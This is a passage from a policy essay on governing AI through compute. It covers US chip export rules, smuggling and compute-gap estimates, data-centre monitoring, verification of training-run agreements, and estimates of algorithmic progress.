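Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

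The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

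"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The bureau calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is about 760 such chips. This is a low threshold, because leading laboratories train their models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

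### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for governing AI through chips, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. Algorithms and data lack most of these properties because they are so easy to copy. The evidence since then supports all four claims, but some much more strongly than others.

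Large data centres are easy to detect. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates for individual sites, and its *Huawei Horinger* page draws on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company statements. Individual chips are much harder to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the processing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The upper figure is more than five times the lower one, even though Epoch AI had indictments and press investigations to work from. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

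Excludability means that someone can keep others from using a thing. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's compute, so many chips got past the controls. Customs records provide some independent support for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The controls still kept out a good deal, since buyers would have little reason to use an illegal and unreliable channel if they could get all the chips they wanted legally. Chips can also be rented and used remotely, whereas enriched uranium has to reach the buyer. A customer in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Kuala Lumpur, so a government that wants to exclude that customer has to watch who uses a data centre as well as who buys the chips.

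Anyone can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, but speed does not fully describe what a chip can do. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing speed but slightly faster memory, which made it good at running models rather than training them. The 2023 rule scored chips by processing performance, so it allowed the H20. The January 2026 rule limits both processing and memory speed, but each new measure gives designers a reason to improve whatever it leaves out.

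Concentration has held up best, though the accelerator market is becoming less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its accelerators, shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. The 86 per cent figure for Nvidia may therefore be out of date. But Google's chips also depend on TSMC, ASML's machines and the same three memory makers, so a control on any of those would affect Google as well as Nvidia.

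### How large the gap is

Estimates of the American lead in compute have grown over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, or five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the shares at 77 and 12 per cent of total compute, or about 6.4 to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), by Parrack for the research organisation Forethought, uses nine to one. These sources count different things, so the increase might partly reflect their methods. They also mostly count chips by location, and some chips in one country serve customers in another.

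China's total compute is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares its writers' two separate estimates. The first, 2.7 million H100-equivalents, is the sum of shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad. The second, 2.8 million, is based on how much compute China's AI services would need. The match gives only limited support to the total, because the second writer admits to a good deal of guesswork.

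Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's largest site had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind. The capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. If that continues, Horinger's planned expansion to 141,000 by early 2028 would give it only about 3 per cent of the largest site's capacity.

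The nine-to-one ratio implies a similar lag. The computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a ninefold increase takes

ln 9 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.4 years

Chinese models trail by much less than this. Epoch AI finds that they have been seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, and never more than 14. The two lags can differ because later developers need less compute to reach a given capability and because, as RAND points out, American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. They use the rest to serve more customers and run more experiments.

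The controls don't account for the whole gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centres. Nobody has a good estimate of how much compute China would have without the controls. The best clue is how much the January 2026 relaxation could add. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so these chips would more than double the total compute that ChinaTalk estimates China has. But the rule would make sales on that scale hard to reach, because Nvidia would first have to ship 6 million H200s to American customers.

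### Huawei's chips and the case for substitution

Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. Without EUV machines, its suppliers have to print fine patterns with older equipment in several passes, and they also struggle to make enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei, and that the ratio will drop to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same two years, the computing power that Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory rises from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two gives the overall ratio:

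- 2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

If both trends continued, China would catch up in memory around 2030, but Huawei would need more than a decade from 2028 to match Nvidia's total output, though a projection that long is rough. Huawei's first chip with a new stacked design, which could narrow the performance gap, is due in 2030. Still, the memory shortage alone is a misleading guide to how long the American advantage could last, because as one bottleneck eases, another takes over.

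China does not need to match Nvidia to have useful chips. In February 2025 Huawei's cloud service began using Ascend chips to run models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because the chips don't have to exchange as much data or work together without interruption for weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that developers will continue to prefer Western chips but argues that they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost.

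Critics of the controls say they speed up this progress. Before 2022 a Chinese laboratory had little reason to buy an Ascend chip, since Nvidia's were better and came with mature software. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no good alternative, and those customers supplied revenue and bug reports. In the earlier formula for how long a control lasts, the controls raise the rate at which China's own supply grows. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" a lead through chip design, cloud computing and innovation.

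That is probably right, but it's hard to say how much difference the controls made. China set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have tried to replace American chips without them. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Washington still allowed Nvidia to sell. The government evidently cares more about self-sufficiency than its AI companies do, and renewed American sales would not end its support for Huawei. They might weaken Huawei's hold on commercial customers, but they would immediately give Chinese laboratories more compute. That immediate gain matters more to anyone who wants to delay China's AI over the next few years, though the growth of a separate Chinese supply chain could matter more to someone concerned with 2035.

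### Denying chips to a rival, or slowing everyone

All the American rules so far are meant to restrict China's access to chips. The January 2026 rule also protects American customers from delays, so its purpose is to let American companies get as many chips as possible while China gets fewer. A policy to slow all frontier development would have to restrict American companies too.

Total output could be limited at several points in the supply chain, and a limit at any one of them would be enough. These limits would take effect at very different speeds. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has for many years, so only the growth of supply would slow. If TSMC packaged fewer accelerators, or the memory makers sold less memory, their customers would notice within months.

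| Government | Companies it would need to direct | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom, Micron | Chip designs, memory, design software, factory equipment |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Fabrication and packaging |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Memory, some fabrication |
| Netherlands | ASML | EUV machines |
| Japan | Equipment and materials makers | Other factory equipment, chemicals |
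| China | Huawei and its suppliers | A separate, much smaller supply; refined minerals |

In theory Taiwan and TSMC could limit the world's supply alone, but they would be giving up their most valuable business, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. In practice the American government would have to want the limit. It could then press other countries to comply through its claim to control goods made with American tools, though allies that went along with denying chips to China might resist a policy that also hurt their best customers. Chip companies would also object much more strongly to a general limit than to denial. Nvidia loses some sales when it can't sell to China, but it can sell many of the same chips elsewhere, which it couldn't do under a general limit. Limiting one company's output would also affect many others that had no part in the decision, because big customers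 are often investors in, suppliers to or rivals of the companies they buy from. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, gathered public documents on such ties and found a network of about 9,700 organisations.

China's agreement matters less at first, because Huawei, with perhaps a two-hundredth of Nvidia's output, could not make up the shortfall if everyone else held back. But if American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year (a rate chosen for illustration), China would close a ninefold gap in a little over three years. A longer slowdown would therefore require China to limit its own production. China could also retaliate earlier by withholding gallium and rare earths.

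Parrack thinks the United States could slow its research somewhat and still keep pace with China because it has much more compute. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. His argument depends on export controls continuing to keep China's compute low. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, makes the related argument that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it first defends its compute advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from such controls, but its argument does not depend on that.

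Export controls may also make a general slowdown harder to arrange later. Each year they remain in place, China has more reason to finish building a supply chain that no American ally can interrupt. Once it does, limiting the world's supply of AI chips will require China's consent from the start.

Even a complete halt to chip sales would leave the existing chips in use. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's chips account for about 60 per cent of all the computing power sold up to then, so a year after a halt the world would have about 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. Companies could still train larger models during that year by taking chips away from customers and other projects, since frontier training uses only part of what they own. Unless someone also checked how companies were using their existing chips, a limit on new ones would slow such training only once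 companies had no more chips to reassign.

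## Monitoring data centres and their use of compute

Checking how companies use the chips they already own requires knowing where those chips are and what they are computing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls data centres and chips the only AI input with a notable physical footprint. Anyone with satellite images can find the biggest sites, but it is much harder to learn what the chips inside are computing.

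### A frontier data centre from outside

SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents of compute and cost $35.8 billion, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its computers can draw 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks one site above it, a 1,037-megawatt complex in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. Microsoft is building a data centre in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028.

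The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a wider range, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Either way, overhead imagery usually gives observers at least a year's notice before a new site starts operating.

Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements and news reports, then studies satellite images and building permits. It can estimate a site's power from the visible cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. About 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts for Colossus 2. That is accurate enough to show that a giant site exists, but not to check whether its operator is staying 10 per cent below an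 agreed limit.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 data centre sites and about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. It focuses on sites of 100 megawatts or more and is based on public sources, so an intelligence agency could presumably find many others.

### Sites that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, while a site with a tenth as many chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. The estimate relies on one open-source project, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out the existence of a deliberately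 hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The amount of compute that a site can run on less than 10 megawatts is growing. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, but the record for electrical power has doubled only every ten, which implies that a given amount of compute needs about 30 per cent less electricity each year. Chinese sites are easier to spot because Huawei's chips use more power for the same compute. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Horinger site has about 2.1 kilowatts of power capacity per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2.

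Electricity meters are of limited help in identifying data centres. A utility can see that a customer draws 10 megawatts day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills do too.

Sales records cover more of the chips but contain less information about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller or unknown owners held 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

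### Electricity and cloud access as levers

Electricity is an imperfect chokepoint, because a company facing a long wait for a grid connection can build somewhere else or generate its own power. The local utility usually has a monopoly, and in 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia, said that a large new data centre might wait up to seven years to be connected. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, got Colossus 2 running quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, where Epoch AI thinks xAI may have expected faster approval.

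Making electricity more expensive would hardly slow anyone. Suppose that Colossus 2 runs at 70 per cent of capacity and pays $80 per megawatt-hour (both figures are assumptions). Leaving out cooling, in a year it would use

946 MW × 0.7 × 8,760 hours ≈ 5.8 million megawatt-hours

and pay about $460 million. The capital cost, spread over five years, is about $7.2 billion a year, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only about 6 per cent. The owners of such sites can afford that. Quartz (2026) reports a projection that the four largest cloud companies would spend $600 billion to $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

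Refusing permission to build data centres or connect them to the grid has a larger effect, though mostly a local one. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began to allow a few again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built a large cluster just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. To slow frontier AI this way, the United States would have to refuse permission nationwide, and for private generators as well as grid connections. This would not restrain China, which controls its own electricity. A government could also cut the power to existing sites, which would take effect faster than any limit on chips but would interrupt every other service that runs there.

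Regulators can influence AI developers through cloud companies because many leading developers rent their compute. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs models in data centres that belong to Amazon and SpaceX. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable for regulation today.

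Checks on customers' identities have had less political support. An American executive order of October 2023 called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The licensing rule of November 2026 addresses the same problem by making exporters responsible for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely.

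Identity checks have the same weakness as DNA screening. A customer can divide the work among several suppliers, so the suppliers have to pool their records to detect this. Ansari compares this to banking, where regulators expect banks to watch for customers who split up their payments. The checks also don't cover companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta. They are most useful against small developers and foreign customers who have no other way to get large amounts of compute.

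### Checks built into the hardware

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing compute and rated whether engineers could build each one. The ratings come from one person's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along. The table lists the main kinds of mechanism.

| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness | Best suited to |
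|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Provider reports chips and hours used | Usable now | Domestic rules |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit the data centre | Usable now | Treaty |
| Customer identity checks | Provider verifies who is renting | Near-term | Domestic rules |
| Chip register | Each chip has a number that officials follow from factory to scrapping | Near-term | Treaty |
| Location check | Trusted servers time a chip's replies | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant version needs research | Agreement between two states |
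| Usage attestation | Chip signs a statement about the work it did | Needs research | Domestic rules |
| On-chip metering | Chip counts its own operations | Needs research | Treaty |
| Proof of training | Inspector recomputes parts of a recorded run | Needs research | Treaty |
| Hardware licence or off-switch | Chip slows or stops unless an authority renews its permission | Needs research | Treaty |
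| Joint approval | A run starts only if several governments sign | Speculative | Treaty |

A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several dozen servers around the world could roughly locate most chips, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. This would help to catch smuggling but would not show what a chip is computing.

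Attestation and metering are ways to check what a chip is computing. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that can sign statements about its software, and counters that record its operations. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, not for checking an owner who wants to mislead an inspector. At the time of Ansari's review, the protected area also did not work across the thousands of linked chips that a frontier run needs.

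A state that owns a chip can take it apart in a laboratory, so Ansari doesn't think governments should wait for tamper-proof hardware. A better standard is that tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find later, as it does with the seals the IAEA puts on nuclear equipment. Off-switches also face a political problem, because few governments would buy chips that another country, probably the United States, could turn off.

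Metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another 4 years to reach enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. The concentration of chipmaking would let governments insist on such features, but Ansari thinks it could erode between 2032 and 2036. The four years for metering to spread also depend on companies continuing to buy chips. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before metering began will be only about 16 per cent of the total after two years and 3 per cent after four. A slowdown that froze chip production would leave unmetered chips in the majority.

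Inspectors may therefore have to add equipment to existing sites, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system for doing so. Simple sensors won't be enough, since Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much undeclared work a monitored machine could be doing. The limit became much tighter when the inspector had more access.

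### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley works through an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips. Undeclared runs above that amount would be forbidden. Neither country would have to limit its declared runs, so the agreement would reduce surprise without slowing development. An agreement to slow development would need the same mechanisms and a cap on declared runs.

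National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that show any later alteration. A joint technical body would receive narrow reports from these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the reports didn't match the evidence, the body would ask for access to the site. The two governments would decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

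A joint inspection body would be unusual. *Who Watches?* (Uppsala University, 2026) examined 31 arms-control agreements and found that the parties to bilateral agreements inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. It also calls for unexplained computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a state that has a powerful patron.

The basic quantity to count is

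operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, the times needed to reach various thresholds are:

| Threshold (operations) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
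| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. EU law imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though it relies on figures that companies report. Satellites are much more useful for enforcing a high threshold. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would pass 10²⁴ operations in three days but take eight years to reach 10²⁷.

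Checking should be easier at declared sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who can question staff and examine the equipment would make a secret run extremely difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten also think declared sites are manageable, because an operator can switch off a whole site if inspectors can't settle their doubts. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first.

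### Secrets, and how much checking is enough

Inspection would expose much more than the size of a training run. To confirm that size, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. A rival could learn from the answers how quickly the other country can assemble compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The same cluster may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day, and this kind of mixing led Vaynman and Volpe to place AI in their dead zone.

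Daley also warns that better monitoring makes spying easier. Reports that each reveal very little may together show how often a laboratory runs experiments or when a new model is due, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspected country must also consider what a future AI system could extract from data it hands over today. It will therefore want to disclose less, which leaves the other side with more doubt and a reason to ask for more access.

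Technical experts can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so checking a test ban required some on-site inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much risk to accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. This was one of several disputes, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

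Opponents of the test ban also argued that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but experts disagreed about how practical it was. A compute agreement would face similar objections, since someone can always describe a more elaborate way to cheat. Daley suggests that both countries test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Seismologists did this for the later nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades.

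False alarms are another source of dispute. If inspectors treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will collapse, but if operators can explain away every anomaly as a fault, the agreement won't deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends that the parties find out beforehand which faults are common and agree on steps for investigating the rest.

How quickly monitors must detect a breach depends on how soon a cheating country could benefit from it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a full pause on frontier development by two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years the same work would take only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to respond, and both countries must pay for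 closer monitoring.

In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 32. At twice the cost, it would not be worth starting. The inputs are assumptions, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it reveals. If those secrets are as valuable as Daley thinks, the agreement would fail sooner.

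### Proving compliance without revealing the work

Arms inspectors have sometimes verified compliance by measuring very little. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that inspectors used under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart without examining the warheads.

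For computing, the nearest equivalent is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that such proofs can work for frontier training runs. In earlier work that Ansari reviews, researchers judged them too inefficient at this scale and suggested checking samples of a run on a neutral computer that both sides trust. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, and special-purpose monitoring devices at ordinary sites. It says this could work within a few years with serious investment.

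A related method would make records hard to falsify without requiring the operator to hand them over. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose computing a short code, or hash, from all the data that enter or leave a data centre. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it will no longer match the data if someone changes them later. An inspector could then ask to check a sample. In the version that *If you can't trust, then verify* explains for general readers, the auditing system releases only a signed message that the site has passed or failed.

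Daley accepts that researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown the same for a whole agreement against a hostile state. An inspector also cannot learn anything about an undeclared site from a proof about a declared run. These methods therefore reduce the drawbacks of allowing access to known data centres, but governments would still need chip registers and intelligence to find the others.

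The history of nuclear inspections is somewhat reassuring about whether inspectors can keep secrets. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970, although states had feared industrial espionage from the start. However, the agency was reporting on its own conduct, and in 2025 Iranian officials accused it of passing information to Israel. A good record may not persuade a government that already distrusts the inspectors.

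### Training across several sites

A compute threshold is easiest to enforce when each training run takes place in one large building. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10²² operations. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 8,000 times as many. It is unclear whether runs of that size can be spread out in this way, but if the threshold is low, smaller runs could still exceed it.

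Spreading a run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. At the speed assumed above, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 145,000 H100s. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite monitoring much more than it weakens a chip register. The register would have to be far more complete than today's sales records.

### Capability gained after training

A trained model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each one, for instance by reasoning longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. A threshold for training runs doesn't cover this extra compute. Daley therefore treats training compute as a useful warning sign for now, but not as a lasting measure of capability.

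Governments could instead count all large-scale computation, but this would mean monitoring the services that ordinary customers use, which would expose much more private and commercial information. In April 2026, Ansari found almost no research on this problem. Researchers have since begun to work on it. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) classifies ways of governing models while they run.

### Thresholds that age

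A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As companies use more compute, ordinary models cross it and inspectors have more runs to examine. Epoch AI estimates that the compute for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a model that once would have crossed the threshold can stay below it. Raising the threshold reduces the number of runs to examine but lets more of these capable models go uninspected.

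Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, the low estimate from the earlier comparison of technologies. After three years, the capability would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A site with 10,000 H100s, which now needs 290 days to reach that capability, would then need 11 days.

The earlier formula also gives a rough idea of how long satellites can protect a capability at the level of the largest known run. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about a fourteenth of the 5 × 10²⁶ that the run took. If the requirement falls to a third each year and the compute that fits within 10 megawatts grows 1.4-fold, the gap closes in

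ln 14 / ln (3 × 1.4) ≈ 1.8 years

This assumes that someone is willing to hide a site and already has the chips. If methods improve faster, the time could be well under a year. A complete chip register would lengthen that time, because the owner would have to hide the purchase of 10,000 chips as well as the building.

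## Algorithms, data, model weights and researchers

How long a limit on chips stays effective depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Their methods, their training data and a finished model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) are all information, so they can be copied. Researchers know how to combine them and can take that knowledge to another employer.

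| Input | Cost to produce | Cost to copy | Main holders | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Salaries, and a great deal of compute for experiments | Almost nothing once published; months of work if secret | Leading laboratories, though many methods are public | Months |
| Model weights | 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a frontier training run | About two hours on a fast internet connection | The developer, or anyone after an open release | Roughly four to seven months until an open model matches a closed one |
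| Data | Little for public text; billions of dollars for specialised data | Almost nothing | Everyone for public text; companies for the rest | At once for public text; slowly for private data |
| Researchers | Years of training | Nobody can copy a person, but a rival can hire one | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China | As long as a job change takes |

### How fast methods improve

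Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. To measure its growth, researchers usually pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fit a trend line to them. Others fit one statistical model to the compute, scores and release dates of many systems. Both methods have little data to draw on, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used.

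Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ widely. The best-known study, of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that wants governments to restrict AI development, estimates 16- to 60-fold for recent models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold.

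The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The 2.7-fold figure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later stages such as training a model to reason. Gundlach holds the data fixed, so better data does not count as progress. MIRI measures how quickly later developers match something that others have already done. Those developers can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's answers, and draw encouragement from knowing that the result is possible.

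The data are also thin. MIRI's figures come from twelve capability levels, and the yearly gain at each ranges from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A critic in the post's forum discussion objected that the result depended on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had made up for poor methods with huge amounts of compute. The author removed the suspect models and still got 16- to 44-fold. The lower figure is the median, which a single outlier cannot change much.

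Developers with more compute may also gain more from the same method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual innovations removed and found that most helped only a little. They estimate that two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as compute grows. An earlier study had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was below 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year.

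That would be good news for anyone relying on hardware limits, but the evidence is weak. Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolates its results to about 100,000 times as much compute as its largest experiments used.

### From yearly gains to years of delay

The table uses the earlier formula for how long a control lasts, t = ln(R/B) / ln(g × h), to show how much these disagreements matter. It keeps the 100-fold shortfall from the earlier example and varies the yearly efficiency gain (g) and the yearly growth in the outsiders' own compute (h).

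| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Outsiders double their compute every year (h = 2) | Outsiders get no more compute (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.0 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 60 | 1.0 year | 1.1 years |

At the lowest rate, freezing the outsiders' supply adds almost six years to the delay. At the highest, it adds two months, which would hardly justify a campaign against smuggling. So a government can't tell how much delay a stricter chip control would add without knowing g, and estimates of g differ by a factor of nearly 40.

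The right rate to use also depends on the kind of slowdown. If a rival is kept behind a leader, it can copy from that leader, so the catch-up estimates are the better guide. If everyone stops at the same point, nobody has a stronger model to copy, and progress beyond that point should be nearer the low estimates. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the apparent improvement in methods comes from using more chips, freezing compute would slow progress further.

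### Whether better methods defeat hardware limits

Barnett, writing about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, expects progress in algorithms to eventually make compute limits unworkable. In the extreme case, someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), however, argues that the same advances also help developers with more compute, who stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences.

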